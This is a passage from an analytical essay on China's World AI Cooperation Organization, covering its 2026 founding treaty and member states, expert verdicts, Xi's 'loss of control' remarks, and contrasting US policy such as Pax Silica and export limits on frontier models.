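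The need for coordination is the stronger half of this case, but it does not show that WAICO could meet that need, since Beijing had published no inspection powers or voting rules for it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that countries which distrust one another need agreements they can verify, and that the technology for this still requires work, according to the meeting transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The chance to help write the missing rules was a better reason for governments to join WAICO early than anything in the proposal itself.

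The free-speech researchers Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from *Nature*'s. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, they argued that China's AI rules amount to "censorship by design". The main regulation on generative AI requires providers to restrict content that might subvert state power or disrupt social order. It also requires developers to keep material that the Communist Party finds politically sensitive out of training data. In a comparison of six jurisdictions that the two researchers wrote with local experts, China ranked last for policies protecting free expression in AI, behind the United States, the EU, Brazil, South Korea and India.

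The ranking is good evidence about Chinese domestic policy but weaker evidence about WAICO, because the Chinese plan does not ask other countries to adopt these content rules. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also found democracies poorly placed to offer an alternative. They criticised the EU's vague duties to prevent "systemic" harm, American state laws against political deepfakes, and White House demands for "neutral" AI.

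### Basu's account of Chinese influence

*China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay from May 2026, explains more fully how Beijing might spread its norms. In it, Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues that China is moving from exporting infrastructure and technical standards to reshaping the rules and institutions of AI governance.

The argument starts with the cyber diplomacy of the 1990s, when American diplomats promoted an open internet in which companies and civil society shared in governance. China had to accept this abroad while it built a censorship system at home, which few countries copied at first. Since then, internet shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance have spread, in Iran and Russia but also in democracies such as India and Indonesia. Basu attributes their spread mainly to domestic politics rather than imitation of China, but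 thinks it gives authoritarian governments an opening. China's influence came largely from its companies' sales of 5G networks and facial recognition systems, which were often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones. These sales gave Beijing leverage over technical standards.

At the UN, China and Zambia chair a Group of Friends for cooperation on AI capacity-building, which has eighty countries and UN entities as members and runs seminars and other events. Before WAICO existed, Basu expected China to use it to build agreement among a smaller set of countries, and then to coordinate their positions at the UN.

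Capacity-building would extend the same influence. China already had an AI cooperation centre for BRICS in Shanghai and another with Laos, both meant to build infrastructure and train specialists. WAICO could enlarge this network. Basu accepts that this help is valuable to the countries receiving it but expects Beijing to keep some control over the technology. For example, a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever it runs, though Basu cites no test of this. The danger also depends on how a country gets the model. Engineers can retrain an open-weight model on their own machines but have much less control over a finished service from a Chinese supplier.

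American withdrawal makes all this easier. In Basu's account, the cuts that worried Thibaut had by 2026 severely weakened the State Department's cyber diplomacy and constrained the civil society groups it funded to counter Chinese proposals on norms and standards. At the start of the year the administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills. Chinese companies, academics and state-organised associations were filling the gap. The American delegation in New Delhi talked about sales instead. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," said Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser.

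### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials and commentators answered the charge of authoritarian ambition by arguing that earlier efforts at AI governance had left countries out. In *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, Xu called existing efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima Process "partial and often exclusionary". Xu said WAICO would complement them and put capacity-building first. In *Beijing's initiative promotes global AI governance*, published in China Daily, Kuhn (2025) wrote that China was promoting AI as a "multinational public good", with open-source models to give poorer countries access. Kuhn conceded that the United States and its allies saw WAICO as a way for China to set the agenda, and thought it naive to expect Washington to agree to a global centre in China.

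The complaint about exclusion has support outside China. *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, published on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's commentary site, found that too many countries are left out of key policy discussions. But exclusion from the G7 is an argument for a body open to everyone, and the UN dialogue was already open to everyone. China therefore needed another reason for WAICO, and its best one was practical help.

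The Chinese case lacked detail here. Xu described a fund financed by royalties on commercial AI, a rapid response unit and voting rights for companies, but cited no document for them. In *From innovation to deployment* (2025), Jun Wu of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that widespread use of affordable AI could do more for the Global South than laboratory breakthroughs. But Wu admitted that China's promises of inclusion were "state-centric and lack operational substance", with no concrete mechanism for transferring technology fairly. The promises might reduce digital inequality or merely rearrange it to China's advantage.

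### Using Chinese AI and endorsing Chinese rules

Huawei and other Chinese companies hold important positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, in large part because of price. Both sides tended to treat the popularity of Chinese technology as a sign of political sympathy, but a government can buy a cheap network without accepting Beijing's views on censorship or the UN.

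Votes at the UN are only slightly better evidence. The Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* reports that more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. The United States was one of them, so co-sponsorship is little evidence of whether the other supporters want state control of AI. Many developing countries do insist on sovereignty in AI governance, as they did at the UN dialogue, but they may have their own reasons, as India and Indonesia did when they adopted internet controls.

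Basu wrote that developing countries used some Chinese products and attended seminars, but had neither explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push nor backed its proposed institutions. The claim about institutions soon went out of date. In July, 29 countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, signed WAICO's founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signing does not disprove his claim about endorsement, because a government can join for the training and computing power without wanting China's rules. Basu expected most developing countries to keep dealing with China, the EU and the United States at once, taking what served their development from each.

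## What changed after 29 countries founded WAICO in July 2026

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, on the eve of that year's WAIC. In the year since Li Qiang had proposed the organisation, commentators had no treaty or list of members to judge it by. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing, which is why Arindrajit Basu could still write in May that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions.

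### Members, treaty and ratification

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats posted to Beijing signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

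The full list of these 37 countries comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, counts Russia as an Asian country, but the table puts it with Europe.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
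| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The 29 founders include Belarus and Serbia, which are European states, and Russia, which few definitions of the Global South would include. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) nevertheless described all 29, including Russia, as countries of the Global South. Six of the founders belong to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, according to the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

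The other claim, that WAICO had no Western and few African participants, comes from a discussion among policy specialists on 23 July, summarised by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, for Brookings. The specialists were right about the West, but ten of the 29 founders, more than a third, were African, and Africa's share stayed about the same when the eight others signed. "Few" is fair only relative to the continent's 54 countries, most of which, including Nigeria and Egypt, are not on the list.

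Under the nine-page treaty, a Council of members takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, SESEC reports. Any state may join, and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an internet governance scholar, pointed out in *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026*, written for the German domain registry DENIC, that the treaty gives no role to anyone outside government. In 2025 Graham Webster had been struck by the Chinese plan's support for multistakeholder governance, while Charles Mok had expected states to keep control, as they did in WAICO.

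WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, as Caixin Global noted, though supporting the UN is one of its three priorities. The other two are capacity-building and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. The RCC also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions.

A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing planned to vastly expand the membership, mostly in the Global South. By the end of August WAICO had 38 members, according to DENIC. It still had 38 on 9 November, when a foreign ministry spokesman invited more countries to join, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China had just become the first country to ratify the agreement, which its legislature's standing committee approved on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). The spokesman still described WAICO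 as in preparation, nearly four months after the signing.

### Xi's offer to developing countries

Xi Jinping opened the conference on 17 July. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) notes that he had never attended before and that Western guests of earlier years, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Eric Schmidt, did not come. Officials came from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), up from the organisers' count of just over 40 the year before.

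Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised an AI system for early weather warnings in 30 countries, as well as centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS. An average of 1,000 training places a year is not much for the whole developing world, but it is more definite than anything in China's 2025 plan, which contained no figures.

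Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* read this as an attack on American export restrictions, and considered it brazen given how Beijing itself treats trade, data and rare earths. The article quoted Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, as saying that China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. A country that lacks the same things may not mind this motive, but it has reason to ask whether China will stay as open once it has caught up.

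DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford, gives a more sympathetic account of the speech's appeal. Its editor-at-large, Johanna Costigan, wrote that Xi's lines about respecting other civilisations were not meant for officials in Washington, who would dismiss them. Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory and fear exclusion from an economy built on AI. Costigan still doubted that Beijing would put cultural diversity before its own politics. She could not imagine China supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters.

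### Verdicts on WAICO

The participants in the Brookings discussion, who spoke anonymously, called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. WAICO itself had promised nothing that an outsider could check. The training places and cooperation centres that Xi had announced six days earlier were China's promises, and China could have kept them without founding an organisation.

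Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), drew much the same distinction in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Blablová thought that WAICO looked, on the evidence so far, like an "institutionalized container" for work that China already does with individual countries, especially in the Global South, and that most readers were wrong to start by treating it as a body for setting norms. It could still help Beijing by bringing in more partners, giving China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and opening channels for selling and deploying Chinese AI. Blablová expected Chinese norms to spread more through the infrastructure and the models than through documents.

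Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, took the political danger more seriously. In the same collection, he argued that WAICO could matter without replacing any existing forum, by bringing governments together, training officials and coordinating research until state control of information seems like ordinary good practice. Members could then argue for it in more influential bodies. Caster called Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe because a European state had lent early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based governance.

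The treaty gives civil society no role, which fits Caster's account. The rest of his account is a forecast, as he acknowledged when he called China's leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. The best test will be whether members begin to take common positions at the UN that they did not hold before. Many of them defended national sovereignty long before WAICO existed, so their continuing to do so would be little evidence of its influence.

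The Strategist shared Caster's concern about the export of illiberal values, but also pointed to China's failed proposal with Russia for a treaty against placing weapons in outer space, introduced in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries took it up, and even some that wanted binding rules did not support it. The comparison is imperfect because governments that join WAICO can hope for training and technology, while the space treaty would only have restricted what they could do.

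In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over governance and a way of moving the Global South onto Chinese technology. Schaefer said China's earlier technology organisations had not been especially successful, but that this one had a better offer than most because many developing countries cannot afford the leading American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. Schaefer would believe in it only when a broader range of countries had signed. Vietnam and Georgia broadened the range a little, but India and Thailand are not on SESEC's list, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference.

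Chatham House argued that China's attempts to lead on governance would lack traction without models like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 just before the conference. It is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it cost far less to run than the leading American models. In August one index of model performance ranked it third, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded nearly a billion times.

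The argument explains why governments listen to China, but not why they would join WAICO, since non-members can download open-weight models too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day the founders signed, so it cannot have influenced their decision, although earlier Chinese models may have. The Brookings participants said that open releases had done more for capacity-building than Chinese diplomacy had.

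China may also not keep its best models open. Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. Schaefer also pointed to the rising cost of training and the growing danger of releasing powerful models to everyone, but thought Xi's speech showed China was not ready to abandon open source yet. The economist Alicia García Herrero, writing for CEIAS, saw the main weakness as commercial, because companies that give away their weights cannot charge a lasting premium and Chinese developers might run short of the money they need to keep competing.

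### What Xi meant by loss of control

Xi went further on the risks of AI than Li Qiang had in 2025 and spoke of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's collection that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. In January, he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session.

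Arcesati was cautious about what Xi meant by human control. Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Safety researchers abroad worry mainly about alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks might reflect that concern, since an inherent risk could lie in a model's design. But an essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, defined human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Chatham House read the term even more politically, as control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

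Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group paid more attention to the passage's place in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end or list it among other subjects. Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early warning system, a few days after discussing AI safety at some length at a national science conference. Lu attributed this "subtle but meaningful posture shift" to China's technical progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant and regulate applications instead. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing also had a reason to show foreign customers that it shared their concerns.

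Lu's explanation fits what Webster heard in Shanghai in 2025, when several people told him that the Americans would run into the dangers first. It also fits Arcesati's doubts, because a government can give safety a higher priority without adopting the safety community's idea of the problem. Lu left open whether action would follow, and noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Such rules would be better evidence of a change than the speech, though Arcesati warned that the result might be tighter control of the industry rather than more safety research.

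### American policy in 2026

Kleinwächter reported that commentators saw WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. WAICO cannot have originated as a response to Pax Silica, because Li proposed it in July 2025 and the State Department did not launch Pax Silica until December. Still, Pax Silica changes the comparison critics drew in 2025, when Chatham House complained that Washington wanted customers rather than partners.

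Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. On 1 July the State Department offered funding for a digital platform that would verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed up their shipment, beginning with Panama's ports. It expected to award three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each.

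Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and participants in the Brookings discussion asked what the group had to offer without a public roadmap. They found its funding small for its ambitions. They made much the same complaints about WAICO.

In the United States, the administration began working more closely with the developers of the most advanced models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit, and Tanner and colleagues found no statement of what the government should do with this access beyond identifying the covered models. The order also puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead. The 2025 plan had assigned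 much of the testing to CAISI, which has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers, but the order gives its parent institute only a consultative role.

The government went beyond voluntary measures later that month. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Development under control*, an article in the Belarusian state outlet SB News. Blablová described the restriction as a brief requirement for export licences. Cameron Kerry of Brookings had warned in 2025 that all-or-nothing export packages would increase partners' fear of dependence. In the title of a 1 July article, he wrote that the new restriction "scorches" the administration's "hopes to export American AI".

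Partners' reactions support Kerry's view. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to the Brookings discussion, and some companies were turning to Chinese models or combining them with American ones. Blablová thought China might now look like the more stable and predictable supplier. SB News, a strongly partisan source, cited the ban to argue that Belarus was right to join WAICO. Open-weight models have an advantage because Beijing could stop future releases but could not take back a model that a foreign government was already running on its own machines.

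Washington also used its contracts to put pressure on AI developers. Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June ordering the government to end contracts with AI companies that keep restricting how officials may use their products, Tanner and colleagues reported.

By 2026, the United States was therefore no longer the purely deregulating country described in the 2025 comparisons. Prerelease access was voluntary, so it was not the kind of binding safety rule that the 2025 plan opposed. But the government had restricted two of the world's most capable models, which made it harder to defend Webster's premise that it does little to restrain American companies. Foreign governments had little say in any of these measures. Washington had not softened its view of global governance much, though it sent a White House adviser to the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue in July after skipping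 the 2025 launch.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then called for an end to zero-sum competition at the Shanghai conference. According to Caixin Global, he offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Kazakhstan also has a seat on a commission of political leaders and technology executives that the ITU launched on 2 July.

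Kazakhstan gave up little by joining both groups, because members of each have few obligations so far. A government can reasonably want both, since Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO with training, technology and, in time, standards. The choice would become harder if Washington limited access to American models to countries that avoid Chinese technology, or if the two powers adopted incompatible standards. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought a split was possible over AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

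Kazakhstan is so far the only one of the 37 countries on SESEC's list that belongs to Pax Silica. The Brookings participants feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. WAICO overlaps more with the Global Partnership on AI, which includes Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. Schaefer called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to that partnership. Brazil and Kenya were also guests at the G7 summit in France a month before they signed in Shanghai.
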